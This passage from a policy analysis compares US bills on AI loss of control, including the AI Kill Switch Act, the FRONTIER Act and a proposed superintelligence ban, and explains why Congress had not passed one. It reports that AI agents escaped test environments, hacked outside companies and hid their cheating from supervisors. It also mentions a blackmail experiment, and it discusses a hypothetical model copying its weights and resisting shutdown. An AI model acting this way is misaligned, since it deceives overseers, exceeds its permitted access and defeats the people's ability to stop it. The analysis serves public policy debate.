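Several other proposals would fund research or build institutions. Representative Brad Sherman's is the most concerned with loss of control. *The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*, an undated page from his office, describes grants and a programme at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, part of the Commerce Department. Researchers would look for ways to detect and prevent self-awareness, ambition, self-preservation and self-replication in AI systems. Sherman consulted Nate Soares, co-author of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in developing the bill. Self-awareness is a doubtful target, since a system could resist shutdown without being conscious, but researchers can test for self-preservation and self-replication. The page describes no duties for developers.

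Steptoe lists some related bills that also had not passed either chamber by August 2026. Senators Maggie Hassan and Jim Banks want prize competitions for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model. Senator Todd Young wants a statutory basis for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department body that tests AI models. Senator Chuck Grassley and Representative Jay Obernolte want to protect employees from retaliation for reporting AI security vulnerabilities or violations, which might bring to light incidents that a company would rather not disclose.

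Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a bill to halt the construction and upgrading of AI data centres until Congress passed a comprehensive AI law. *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary of the bill, quotes a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be done "safely and controllably". In Steptoe's account, however, the conditions for lifting the moratorium are about federal review of AI products before release, gains for workers, energy prices, the environment and local consent. Loss of control is part of the argument for the bill but not a separate condition. Since the moratorium covers only construction and upgrades, companies could keep training models in existing data centres.

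The last major proposal before the summer incidents was the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), which Nathaniel Moran introduced on 25 June 2026. Moran had earlier asked Clark about AI that designs AI, and he was no longer willing to rely on Clark's assurance that companies would publish what they found. *Rep. Moran Introduces AI Incident Reporting Act*, from the Office of Representative Moran, states that the country has had no clear and formal way to learn when something goes wrong.

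The Secretary of Commerce would decide which models and developers to cover, based on capability or other thresholds. A covered developer would have seven days to report certain events once it knew, or reasonably believed, they had happened. The first category is a model attempting to evade oversight, deceive its evaluators, resist shutdown or modification, or otherwise undermine its operators' ability to control it. This is a narrower and better description of loss of control than the Hawley–Blumenthal list. Other categories include a model trying to copy its own weights out of a test environment, or showing unprompted that it can greatly speed up AI research. Some near misses also count, if luck rather than the developer's safeguards prevented the harm.

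The most important exception is for tests. A developer need not report behaviour that appeared only in an evaluation designed to elicit it, if the model is not in production use and the behaviour doesn't suggest that the model would do the same in deployment. The blackmail experiment that Clark described would probably fall under this exception, depending on how Anthropic judged the last condition. The exception is reasonable for a contrived laboratory scenario, and requiring a report every time might discourage companies from looking for such behaviour. It became awkward within weeks, when AI agents got out of test environments. A developer could argue that the exception applied because a hacking test had elicited the hacking, although the bill's separate category for dangerous cyber capabilities might still require a report.

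Commerce could fine a company up to $2 million for each violation, and each further day would count as a new violation. The department would have to tell congressional leaders and committee chairs about an imminent or continuing serious risk within 48 hours. But no government could use the reported information to regulate or take enforcement action against the developer, except to enforce the reporting duty or to deal with a risk to national security or public safety. This protection should make companies more candid, but a report of a model resisting shutdown would not lead to an order to shut it down unless another law gave the government that power. LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) records that the bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee and lists no co-sponsors.

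A much larger text, *The Great American AI Act Discussion Draft* (2026), was also circulating that month. Representative Lori Trahan's office published it, but nobody had yet introduced it as a bill. Critics quoted in the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* called the draft a giveaway to the industry because it would override state laws.

Four proposals had a full text and rules for developers. Only one of them clearly gave an official the power to block a model, and it did not cover loss of control. Two others named loss of control, but neither gave anyone the power to block a model that failed a test.

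| Proposal | Who is covered | Enforcing body | Penalty | Names loss of control? | Power to stop a model? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley–Blumenthal framework, 2023 | Developers of advanced general-purpose or high-risk models | New independent body | Not specified | No | Only by implication, through licensing |
| Preserving American Dominance in AI Act, 2024 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations; some chip sellers, cloud providers and data centres | Commerce Department | Up to $1 million a day; up to 10 years in prison | No | Yes, before release, for weapons and cyber risks |
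| AI Risk Evaluation Act, 2025 | Developers of models above 10²⁶ operations | Energy Department | At least $1 million a day | Yes | Only if the developer does not take part |
| AI Incident Reporting Act, 2026 | Developers that Commerce designates | Commerce Department | Up to $2 million per violation per day | Yes, in substance | No |

### What became law

Congress can impose duties over AI when its members agree on the harm. The TAKE IT DOWN Act, signed in May 2025, made it a crime to publish sexually exploitative images of people without their consent, including AI-generated ones, and gave platforms 48 hours to remove them after notice. It is the only enacted law in Steptoe's selective tracker, and it does not address whether anyone can control a model. Congress has instead legislated on catastrophic risk and human control through the defence bill.

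The earliest provision began as the *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022*, which was before the Senate in June 2022, five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. A version of it became part of the NDAA for fiscal 2023. Under the section of the U.S. Code titled *Assessment of global catastrophic risk*, the Secretary of Homeland Security and the head of the federal emergency agency must coordinate an assessment with senior officials from the White House and from departments including State, Justice, Energy and Health. A report to Congress was due within a year and then every ten years, covering dangers such as pandemics, nuclear war, asteroids and supervolcanoes. The act includes AI under emerging technologies, and covers both accidental and deliberate threats from them.

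RAND, a research institute, prepared this assessment for the Department of Homeland Security and published it in October 2024, with AI as one of six hazards. Congress had ordered the study, whose scope included accidents with advanced AI, before most members had heard a witness describe one. But the ten-year interval between assessments suits a hazard like asteroids better than AI, and the act does not require companies to respond to the findings.

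The NDAA for fiscal 2025, signed in December 2024, declares it US policy that the use of AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that carrying out a president's decision to use nuclear weapons requires positive human action. This provision addresses a very dangerous form of lost control, but it is a statement of policy and sets no penalty. It also required little change, because the Pentagon had already committed in its 2022 nuclear review to keeping a human in the loop. In 2023, Senator Edward Markey and Representative Ted Lieu had proposed a firmer rule, a ban on spending federal money to launch a nuclear weapon with an autonomous system that lacked meaningful human control.

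The NDAA for fiscal 2026, signed in December 2025, required the Secretary of Defense to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026, led by the deputy secretary and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The committee must forecast how AI may develop, including towards AGI, and assess what rival countries are doing. It must also propose how the department should adopt, govern and limit the risks of systems more advanced than today's. Its remit is the military's own use of AI, so it has no authority over the companies that build the models. The committee's progress is hard to judge from outside because its report to Congress is not due until 31 January 2027.

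## What would the bills written since July 2026 do?

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had got out of a closed research environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. Politico's *House AI ‘kill switch’ bill unveiled as OpenAI hack raises alarms* (2026) described two of OpenAI's most advanced models hacking Hugging Face on their own. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) counted more than a thousand agents. Both can be right, since one model can power many agents at once. The agents were looking for the answers to an assignment and tried to hide the cheating, while admitting to one another that they were going against what their supervisors had asked.

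Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. Their instructions described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. Meta and Google also confirmed that their models had entered real companies' systems during tests.

Members of Congress had already drafted much of the text of the bills they presented as an answer to these incidents. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Democrat Ted Lieu and Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced in the House on 23 July, carries a drafting stamp of 13 July, eight days before OpenAI's disclosure. The FRONTIER Act, released the same week, grew out of the discussion draft that circulated in June. The incidents mainly drew attention to the bills. Lieu argues in *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year* (2026),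 a page from his office, that Congress should pass his bill by the end of the year because advanced models are already hacking other companies.

### The AI Kill Switch Act

The bill would put the Department of Homeland Security in charge, working through its cybersecurity agency. It would apply to a company that runs an AI system developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power, offers it to outsiders through a hosted service or something similar, and earned at least $500 million from "such technology" in the previous calendar year.

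If a court took those last words to mean the particular model, a new model could not qualify in its first calendar year, and a model still being tested, with no outside users, might not qualify at all. The department could correct this when it updates the definitions by rule, which it would have to do within 90 days of enactment and every year after that.

Also within 90 days, the Secretary of Homeland Security would have to issue rules requiring each covered company to keep the technical means to:

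- stop the model from running
- cut off its users
- suspend particular accounts or patterns of use that pose a risk
- shut the system down altogether

The Secretary would also have to consider gentler steps, such as slowing the model, limiting its computing power, disabling one capability, or moving an operation that depends on it to a backup or an earlier version. Moving the operation matters if, for example, a hospital has come to rely on the model. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), on the site of the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, reports that the bill would establish this graduated scale, but the bill would only require the Secretary to consider these steps.

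#### What triggers a shutdown order

The Secretary could order a company to use these means after a "covered incident", which is any of four things:

1. The model sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down.
2. The model does something its developer or operator did not intend, and at least 10 people die or the economic damage reaches $100 million.
3. The model conceals a capability, an intention or an action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism.
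4. A loss-of-control scenario occurs, meaning that the model pursues a goal its developer or operator did not intend.

As examples of the fourth, the bill says a model might disobey instructions in a high-stakes setting such as critical infrastructure, change its own safety restrictions, subvert a monitor, or gain access to its own weights without permission. This is narrower than the seven-part list in the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, because it applies only when the model is pursuing an unintended goal. But officials would have to infer that goal from the model's behaviour. If a model running a dam opened the gates because of a fault, and not in pursuit of a goal, the incident might count only if it killed ten people or did $100 million of damage.

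The third trigger has no minimum level of harm, so it would arguably cover a coding assistant that deleted one line from an activity log to hide a mistake. Companies might have to report many trivial events. The main protection against an excessive response is that any order must be proportionate.

The text also requires an incident that "has occurred", so the department could not act against a model that could cause a catastrophe but had not yet done anything on the list. Politico, however, wrote that the department could act against models the government deems too dangerous, and *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, refers to systems that can cause catastrophic harm.

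#### Who decides, and what follows

The bill mandating kill switches for AI models would give the power to order a shutdown only to the Secretary of Homeland Security, who must consult the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Nextgov/FCW's *Lawmakers introduce bill mandating kill switches for AI models* incorrectly describes all three officials as gaining that power.

A company that received an order would have to preserve the model's weights and telemetry (the records of what the system did), warn its users as far as practicable, and confirm that it had complied. The department would then check compliance by audit, inspection or other forensic means. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and if it got no answer within five days, the request would count as refused. The order would stay in force meanwhile. The company could also go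 to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The Secretary would have to report each order to Congress, but the bill sets no deadline.

The bill would give companies 15 days to report a covered incident, compared with seven in Moran's own incident-reporting bill from a month earlier. Breaking the general rules could cost up to $2 million a day, and violating the emergency provisions up to $20 million. Unlike the Romney bill of 2024, this bill has no prison term.

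The bill's biggest weakness is an exception for testing. None of the four triggers counts if it happens during "red-teaming or other structured testing". Red-teaming means attacking a system on purpose to find its flaws. The bill limits the term to controlled environments, so the exception probably stops applying once a model escapes its environment. But the bill sets no such limit on "other structured testing". Lieu cited the Hugging Face attack as proof that the country needs the bill, yet OpenAI could argue that the bill would not have applied because the attack happened during a structured test.

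#### Would the switch work?

The obvious objection is that a capable model may resist being shut down. It might disable the shutdown mechanism, or start a copy of itself on a computer its developer doesn't control, where the mechanism couldn't stop it.

The text partly addresses this problem by making interference with a shutdown a trigger, along with gaining unauthorised access to the weights while pursuing an unintended goal. The Secretary could therefore act on a failed attempt, before a copy was running elsewhere. The company must also maintain a capability to shut the model down, so a switch that the model could easily defeat would arguably break the rules even if nobody had yet tried to use it. Limiting computing power, one of the gentler steps, has the advantage of working through the hardware, so it doesn't rely on the model to obey an instruction.

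But the bill doesn't require anyone to test the switch against a model that resists shutdown. The Secretary could add such a test to the rules, but the only shutdown standards the bill itself calls for are voluntary. An order binds the covered company, so it would not apply to anyone else whose server was running a stolen or escaped copy.

Supporters regard the switch as a minimum. Mark Beall, a witness at the House China committee's 2025 hearing, now compares it to the brakes on a car. That seems right for incidents involving models that their operators can still reach, which will probably be most of them. In those cases, it is useful to settle in advance who may order a stop.

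### The FRONTIER Act

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would regulate developers before anything has gone wrong. Its lead sponsors are the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. The bill sorts developers into tiers by size, and each tier in this table also has the duties of the tiers above it.

| Developer | Who qualifies | Main duties |
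|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Any company that has trained, or started training, a model above 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report with each new model; report critical safety incidents |
| Large | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion spent on AI development | Publish and follow a safety framework; hire an outside auditor every year; register; report regularly on risks from internal use |
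| Very large | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion spent on AI development | Hire a licensed independent assessor, which reports at least every six months |

Policy Gradients, a publication of the Foundation for American Innovation, explains that the auditor checks whether a developer has followed its own framework, while the assessor judges whether its safety practices are good enough. The assessor's test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A developer that optimistically expected its model to cure several diseases could therefore justify a considerable risk of disaster, and the assessor would have to put a value on both the cures and the risk.

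The bill defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute, in one incident, to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or to more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or "evading control" by its developer or user. Loss of control is thus one of the bill's main concerns, but the bill never defines the phrase.

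Loss of control also counts as a critical safety incident, as do unauthorised access to a model's weights, harm from a catastrophic risk, and deception that subverts the developer's controls and materially increases that risk. Developers would have 72 hours to report an incident to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, and 24 hours to tell a law enforcement agency if the incident put people in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

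This bill's exception for tests is much narrower than the Kill Switch Act's. It covers only deception during an evaluation designed to elicit deception. It would not cover a model that escaped a test and hacked another company, so OpenAI would probably have had to report the Hugging Face attack as a loss of control.

#### Emergency orders

The Secretary of Commerce could suspend or restrict a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. Unlike the power in the Romney bill, this one would cover development and internal use as well as release. Policy Gradients calls this provision unique, though the Kill Switch Act would give Homeland Security a comparable power.

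The Secretary could first issue a provisional order on a preliminary judgment, without warning if the danger left no time for one. This order could last up to 45 days. The developer would have ten days to ask for a hearing, at which the Secretary would have to show adequate evidence. A final order would require a written finding and last 90 days, and each renewal would need a new finding. Until a final order was issued, courts could block the provisional order only on constitutional grounds. A developer that ignored an order could owe $10 million a day, and anyone who wilfully broke one could go to prison for up to ten years.

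Unless the Secretary decided otherwise, an order would also cover fine-tuned versions of the model and any later model that the developer trained largely on the suspended model's outputs. Without this rule, a company could avoid the suspension by making a small change to the model and renaming it.

The FRONTIER Act and the Kill Switch Act would cover different dangers. If a model sabotaged a shutdown but harmed nobody, Homeland Security could act under the Kill Switch Act. Commerce could act under the FRONTIER Act only if the episode pointed to an imminent risk of mass casualties or enormous damage. If testers found that a model about to be released could cripple a power grid, Commerce could stop the release, but Homeland Security couldn't act until an incident had happened. A law that allowed action in both cases would cover much more than either bill.

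Congress would have to do some rewriting to enact both the FRONTIER Act and the Kill Switch Act. Under the FRONTIER Act, federal officials, including the president, could restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk only through the act's own emergency orders. Another law could authorise such a restriction only if it expressly referred to the section on those orders, and the Kill Switch Act does not refer to it.

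#### Gaps and revisions

The emergency power would take effect on the day of enactment. Safety frameworks would be due a year later at the earliest. Commerce would have 180 days to write the rules for licensing independent assessors, and assessments would start up to a year after it licensed the first assessor with room for a client.

The Under Secretary could raise the computing and revenue thresholds but not lower them. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan describes this as a way to keep the law aimed at developers whose work poses catastrophic risk. As with the Hawley–Blumenthal threshold, Congress would have to act again to extend the law to smaller models.

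The July text also barely covers containment. A developer must explain in its framework how it secures model weights and responds to incidents, but the bill doesn't specifically require it to explain how it keeps a model under test off the open internet, which is where the summer's failures occurred. Kelley (2026), in *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act*, reported that Representative Suhas Subramanyam, a Democrat, wanted to add such language and have the committee take up the bill in September. Trahan proposed revisions on 19 November. A sponsor's revisions don't change the bill listed on LegiScan until a committee or the House adopts them or the sponsors introduce a new bill.

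The bill would also displace some state laws on frontier AI, and members dispute how far it should go.

### The SAFE AI outline and the superintelligence ban

Also on 19 November, Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy announced the SAFE AI Act in *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), from the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs. The act was still an outline, a much earlier stage than the FRONTIER Act has reached. Its sponsors would have to write the bill's text and get it through both chambers in about six weeks, or start again in the next Congress. Senate leaders were still working on their own draft.

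Sanders and the Democratic representative Greg Casar want to stop the most capable systems from existing at all. MeriTalk, a trade publication, reported that Sanders introduced the bill on 3 September, but Senator Bernie Sanders's office called it "forthcoming legislation" that day, and Axios noted that the full text was not out. The sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, sets out two ways for a system to count as banned:

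- It matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of domains or tasks, or someone could easily modify it to do so.
- It is capable enough to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, including by overthrowing or undermining the US government.

The first definition is broad enough to ban artificial general intelligence as well as superintelligence. MeriTalk and Common Dreams, a progressive news site, describe a ban on systems that surpass people, but the definition also covers systems that "match" them. Current models already equal skilled professionals at many tasks, so a prosecutor could argue that some products on sale today are illegal. Their developers would reply that the models still fail at too many other things. The summary doesn't specify how many domains count as a broad range.

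The second definition is closer to loss of control, and it would cover a system with narrow but dangerous abilities. But it is harder to apply, because nobody can safely test whether a model could overthrow a government. Regulators would have to infer this from smaller abilities, such as hacking, persuasion and long-range planning. The word "undermining" might also cover a model that is very good at producing political propaganda.

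Alongside the permanent ban, the bill would pause advanced AI development until a new cabinet-level agency was running and had set rules and a process for reviewing models. The agency would monitor frontier systems at every stage and supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities and the destruction of any superintelligence. The summary lists the ability to subvert shutdown commands among the capabilities whose removal the agency would oversee, so a developer might be able to remove that ability and keep the model. Common Dreams, however, reported that the bill would prohibit programs with that ability.

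Individuals who broke the ban or the pause could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could face the "corporate death penalty", which normally means forced dissolution. The bill would also make it US policy to seek international agreements against superintelligence. That partly answers the objection that other countries would carry on developing it, though the bill could not make them agree.

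### What if a model copied itself?

Suppose a developer big enough to meet every threshold is testing an unreleased model. Overnight, the model copies its weights to another company's server and starts running there. It has harmed nobody when an engineer notices in the morning.

The Kill Switch Act would apply only if it covers unreleased models and the escape did not happen during structured testing. A copy running on a stranger's server is hard to describe as a test, so the incident probably counts if the Department of Homeland Security's rules cover the model. The developer would have 15 days to report it. The Secretary of Homeland Security, after consulting Commerce and the intelligence director, would decide how to respond and could order the developer to shut down the model and preserve its weights and records. The order would not bind the server's owner. If the developer could not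 stop the copy on that server, the department might fine the developer for lacking a working switch, but the fine would not stop the copy either.

The FRONTIER Act would set quicker and clearer reporting rules. It treats unauthorised exfiltration of weights as a critical safety incident, which the developer would have 72 hours to report. The text doesn't require a human to have taken the weights, and it makes no exception for tests. If the developer's independent assessor found that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the assessor would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. Commerce could demand an extra assessment without waiting for that alert.

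The Secretary of Commerce could then suspend all work on the model and its descendants, but only after concluding that the escape created an imminent risk of catastrophe. This would probably be easy to argue if the model had already shown it could break into companies. It might not be easy for a weaker model, and the developer could then keep testing the original while the escaped copy ran elsewhere. An order would bind the developer, its affiliates, and anyone who knowingly joined them in the suspended work, so it would not cover a hosting company that had unknowingly rented space to an escaped model.

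The Sanders–Casar bill might have barred the developer from building the model during the pause. After the pause, the new agency would decide whether the model was superintelligent. The model's copying of itself would be evidence of the kind of ability the second definition covers, but would not be enough to decide the question. The agency could supervise the removal of the dangerous capability, or the destruction of the model if it met either definition. The sponsors' summary includes no deadline for reporting an escape and no method for finding copies outside the developer's control.

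All three proposals are weakest on the hardest part of the case, the copy on someone else's machine. A provision that let officials order a cloud or hosting company to stop running a named model would help, at least inside the United States.

By the four tests, the three proposals go well beyond anything Congress has enacted. No one can apply these tests to the SAFE AI Act until it has a text.

| Proposal | Names loss of control? | Orders it studied? | Imposes binding duties? | Creates a power to stop a system? |
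|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | Yes, with a definition | No general study; a report to Congress on each order | Yes: keep a means of shutdown, report incidents within 15 days | Yes: Homeland Security, after an incident |
| FRONTIER Act, July text | Yes, without a definition | Partly: yearly reports to Congress on incidents | Yes: frameworks, audits, assessments, reports within 72 hours | Yes: Commerce, if catastrophic risk is imminent |
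| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, sponsors' summary | Yes, in substance | Partly: a new agency monitors models and an expert board advises it | Yes: a permanent ban and a temporary pause | Yes: the new agency, including supervised destruction |

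## Why has Congress not passed a law on frontier AI safety?

In September 2026, two Republicans, Senate Majority Leader John Thune and Senate Commerce Committee chair Ted Cruz, were negotiating a draft bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat. Unlike the bills described so far, this draft had the backing of the people who decide when the Senate votes. The talks had stalled by the end of the month.

### The Senate leaders' draft

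On 8 September Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, announced on social media that he was resigning from Anthropic over what he saw as irresponsible development, according to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026). He warned that the race to build self-improving models could end in human extinction. LaCasse (2026), in *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond*, recounts that people close to the Senate talks told Semafor the resignation was the main motive for the bill. They thought the bill was the only realistic chance of a safety law before the November elections.

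The resignation can't have prompted the bill, though, because Klobuchar had said on 30 July that she and Thune would advance a bill on AI risks "immediately" after the August recess (Whitford, 2026). Aides told Roll Call that the draft built on a bill the two senators had got through committee in the previous Congress (*AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails*, 2026). Coxon's warning probably made an existing project more urgent.

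The senators had not published the bill's text by mid-September, so accounts of its terms come from anonymous aides and a lobbyist who spoke to Reuters. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises them. Developers of the most advanced models would have a duty of care, requiring them to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The government could block the release of certain models it judged unsafe, and companies could challenge the decision in federal court. The draft would also override state AI laws. A later Reuters report, *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), added that the senators were considering letting the commerce secretary demand proof that a developer was taking reasonable precautions.

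On paper this would meet two of the four tests, a binding duty and a power to stop a system. It is less clear whether it would have dealt with loss of control. Cruz described the project publicly as a response to catastrophic risks involving biological or nuclear threats, which are mostly problems of misuse. A power to block releases would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI was still testing the models that carried it out. The duty of care might have covered the attack if it applied to models in development.

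The negotiators disagreed most about who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar insisted that developers work with government experts to verify and test their models. Cruz was wary of giving officials that much authority. By 15 September Thune was telling reporters that he would see whether the bill "gets any traction", and his deputy, John Barrasso, did not expect a vote. Two weeks later Cruz and Klobuchar confirmed that no committee would act before the election. Cruz said he was frustrated that there was still no bipartisan agreement (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*).

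On 29 September, the day that report appeared, Democrat Mark Warner tried to pass a different bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that works only if no senator objects. His bill would create an AI Safety Board in the Commerce Department with power to set enforceable standards. Developers would have to give the board access to new models at least 45 days before release and report incidents within 30 days, or within 72 hours if they posed an imminent threat to national security. Cruz objected. Roll Call's *Congress continues back-seat role as AI execs feted at White House* (2026) reports that he argued the bill gave the board and the department too much authority, and said he preferred a role for "independent judges".

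Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal were meanwhile pressing congressional leaders for a vote on their year-old bill to have the Energy Department test advanced models. In the letter that Solender obtained, they argued that swarms of rogue agents had removed any doubt about the danger and that "industry-led evaluations are not enough". Hawley told reporters that the administration was already doing some of this testing informally, and that he wanted a firmer process to keep it going. The request was modest, since the bill was already written and had a sponsor from each party, but the bill got no further than the leaders' draft.

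### Preemption

Republican leaders want a federal AI law largely because it could replace state laws. Cruz said on 29 September that any federal standard for advanced AI "must also address the burgeoning patchwork of state laws". Many Democrats will accept replacing state laws only in return for a strong federal standard, and some won't accept it at all.

Cruz had tried to limit state laws without offering a federal standard. In 2025 he proposed letting states draw on a $500 million AI infrastructure fund only if they gave up regulating AI for ten years, The Texas Tribune (2025) reported. Supporters argued that a mass of state rules would slow American companies competing with China, and Sam Altman told Cruz it was hard to imagine complying with 50 sets of regulation, according to PBS News. Opponents included 40 state attorneys general and 17 Republican governors. Cruz agreed with Republican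 Marsha Blackburn to cut the period to five years and exempt certain laws, but the deal collapsed during the final round of amendments, according to Inside Privacy. The Senate then voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, The Markup (2025) reported.

President Trump pursued the same goal in an executive order on 11 December 2025. He told the attorney general to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify state laws it considered onerous. He also threatened to withhold broadband money from some states. But a president can't cancel state laws by executive order, so Trump also told his advisers to draft a bill for Congress that would override them. The bill was to leave some subjects, including child safety, to the states.

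No federal statute is in force, so the state laws at stake impose the only binding American duties written specifically for frontier developers. California's 2025 frontier law, SB 53, requires developers to report critical safety incidents, including a loss of control that causes death or injury. In September 2026 Governor Gavin Newsom signed two more bills. One requires a state agency to designate independent organisations to assess frontier models, and the other sets up a register of AI auditors. LaCasse notes that neither bill includes the kill switch requirement in SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024.

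The House draft that became the FRONTIER Act was narrower than Cruz's moratorium. Roll Call (2026) reported that it would preempt state laws on the development of AI for three years but leave state laws on its use in place. According to Your AI Reference (2026), which cites a document from Representative Trahan's office, the draft would also preempt a California law on disclosing training data and "federalize" the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois, which seems to mean replacing them with similar federal duties. Even this version put off some Democrats and safety advocates.

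On 16 September, 20 organisations and five individuals set out their minimum terms in a letter to the Senate's leaders, published by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026). They asked for binding government standards, mandatory independent audits, and a federal floor that states may exceed. They also complained that companies have not been fully open about "loss-of-control incidents with unreleased models". The signatories range from Public Citizen to the socially conservative Institute for Family Studies, and include Alex Bores, who sponsored New York's frontier AI law.

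Their worry about preemption is reasonable, because a weak federal law that displaced stronger state laws could leave frontier developers with fewer duties than they have now. The case for a single standard is also reasonable, because an escaped model won't stay in one state and no state has the federal government's classified information or intelligence agencies. A bargain that exchanges preemption for strong federal duties is possible in principle, but the senators would have to agree on the duties first, and in September they had not.

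### Opposition from the president and the speaker

Trump was not asking for such a law. On 14 September he wrote on social media that AI taking over the world and destroying humanity was "a HOAX". In another post that day he said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president, and that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over AI companies. The House speaker, Mike Johnson, said the companies could police themselves.

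On 29 September Trump and Johnson had lunch at the White House with technology executives, including Anthropic's Dario Amodei and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg. When asked afterwards why anyone should trust the executives to regulate themselves, Trump replied, "Because they're outstanding people." He and the executives signed a joint commitment that makes each company responsible for developing its own technology safely, but also states that "over time, it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". Johnson praised the industry's principles and promised no legislation.

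As speaker, Johnson could keep a bill off the House floor whatever the Senate did. Trump could veto one. His public contempt for the subject also made it politically risky for Republicans to vote for a bill he might veto. Some Republicans still broke with him. Thom Tillis, who was retiring, disputed the word "hoax", although he wanted the industry to work out its own rules before Congress wrote any of them into law. Hawley called for mandatory testing before release in a newspaper article published on the day of the lunch.

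Congress also failed to act under President Biden, who was more favourable to regulation, so White House opposition can't be the only reason. In late 2024 several bipartisan AI bills had industry support, including one to give the government's AI Safety Institute a basis in law. Axios (2024) reported that Cruz and a few other Republicans kept the bills out of must-pass legislation because Cruz saw them as an extension of the Democrats' regulatory approach. Even the institute bill failed, though the institute's work with companies was voluntary and the bill placed no duties on developers.

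### The race with China

The most common argument against a law is that the US would lose its lead in AI to China. On 15 September, Johnson ruled out a moratorium on AI development because "then we will lose our edge to China", Roll Call reported. Cruz described AI as an economic and ideological race, and Trump wrote that President Xi had just announced that China would do nothing to stand in the way of AI.

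The argument holds only if American rules would slow American companies enough to matter, Chinese companies would avoid similar burdens, and a Chinese lead would be more dangerous than the harms the rules might prevent.

The first assumption is strongest against a moratorium, the bill Johnson had in mind, and much weaker against most of the other bills. Reporting an incident within 72 hours and keeping a working off switch both take a developer little time. Longer reviews before release could delay a model by months, which would matter more if the two countries' models were close in ability. Trump's version of the second assumption is hard to reconcile with Xi's speech in July, when he named loss of control as a risk, or with the binding rules that Chinese agencies already impose on AI companies.

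The two sides differ mainly on the third assumption. Mark Beall and Jill Tokuda both challenged it at the June 2025 hearing, arguing that the winner may not control what it builds and that an uncontrolled system built in either country would threaten both. The companies that confirmed break-ins by their models in the summer of 2026 were all American, so Congress has no good reason to treat loss of control as a problem only for rivals.

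However, an American law would not bind a Chinese developer, so it would remove only part of the risk if an uncontrolled Chinese model could do the same harm. That is a reason to seek an agreement with China as well, as Beall did, but hardly to leave American models unregulated in the meantime.

Gioino (2026), in *Newly reelected Sen. John Hickenlooper sketches Democrats' AI line*, reports that Hickenlooper, a Democratic senator from Colorado, wants the United States to race China while regulating frontier models as it does nuclear weapons and aeroplanes. The United States led in both fields under strict federal rules. But a regulator can inspect an aircraft against well-understood standards, whereas nobody yet has a test that shows a frontier model will stay under control.

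The race argument has helped another kind of AI law, export controls on chips. Congress passed the main statute behind these controls, the Export Control Reform Act, as part of the defence bill (NDAA) for fiscal 2019. In October 2025 the Senate added a measure to its version of the NDAA that would have made chipmakers offer their most advanced products to American buyers before selling them to China, but the final law left it out. Although a defence bill is not a certain route, export controls fit naturally in one, and a member can support them without conceding that American models are dangerous. They also don't require Congress to displace any state's safety law.

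### Committees and the calendar

Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Commerce Committee, was not part of the talks among Thune, Klobuchar and the committee's chairman. *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* (Gold, 2026) reported that she posted her concerns on social media on 9 September, the day before news of the draft broke. On the Senate floor a week later, she called for strong federal standards, independent testing and "real safeguards".

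It is hard to separate principle from rivalry in Cantwell's position. Her own bill, reintroduced in February with Republican Todd Young, would have the government's AI testing centre develop voluntary standards with industry, according to Axios' *Senators revive bipartisan AI innovation bill* (2026). The leaders' draft, with its duty of care and power to block releases, sounds stricter. Cantwell may have wanted more after the summer's incidents, feared that preemption would cancel out the gains, minded that others were writing the main AI bill in her committee's field, or all three.

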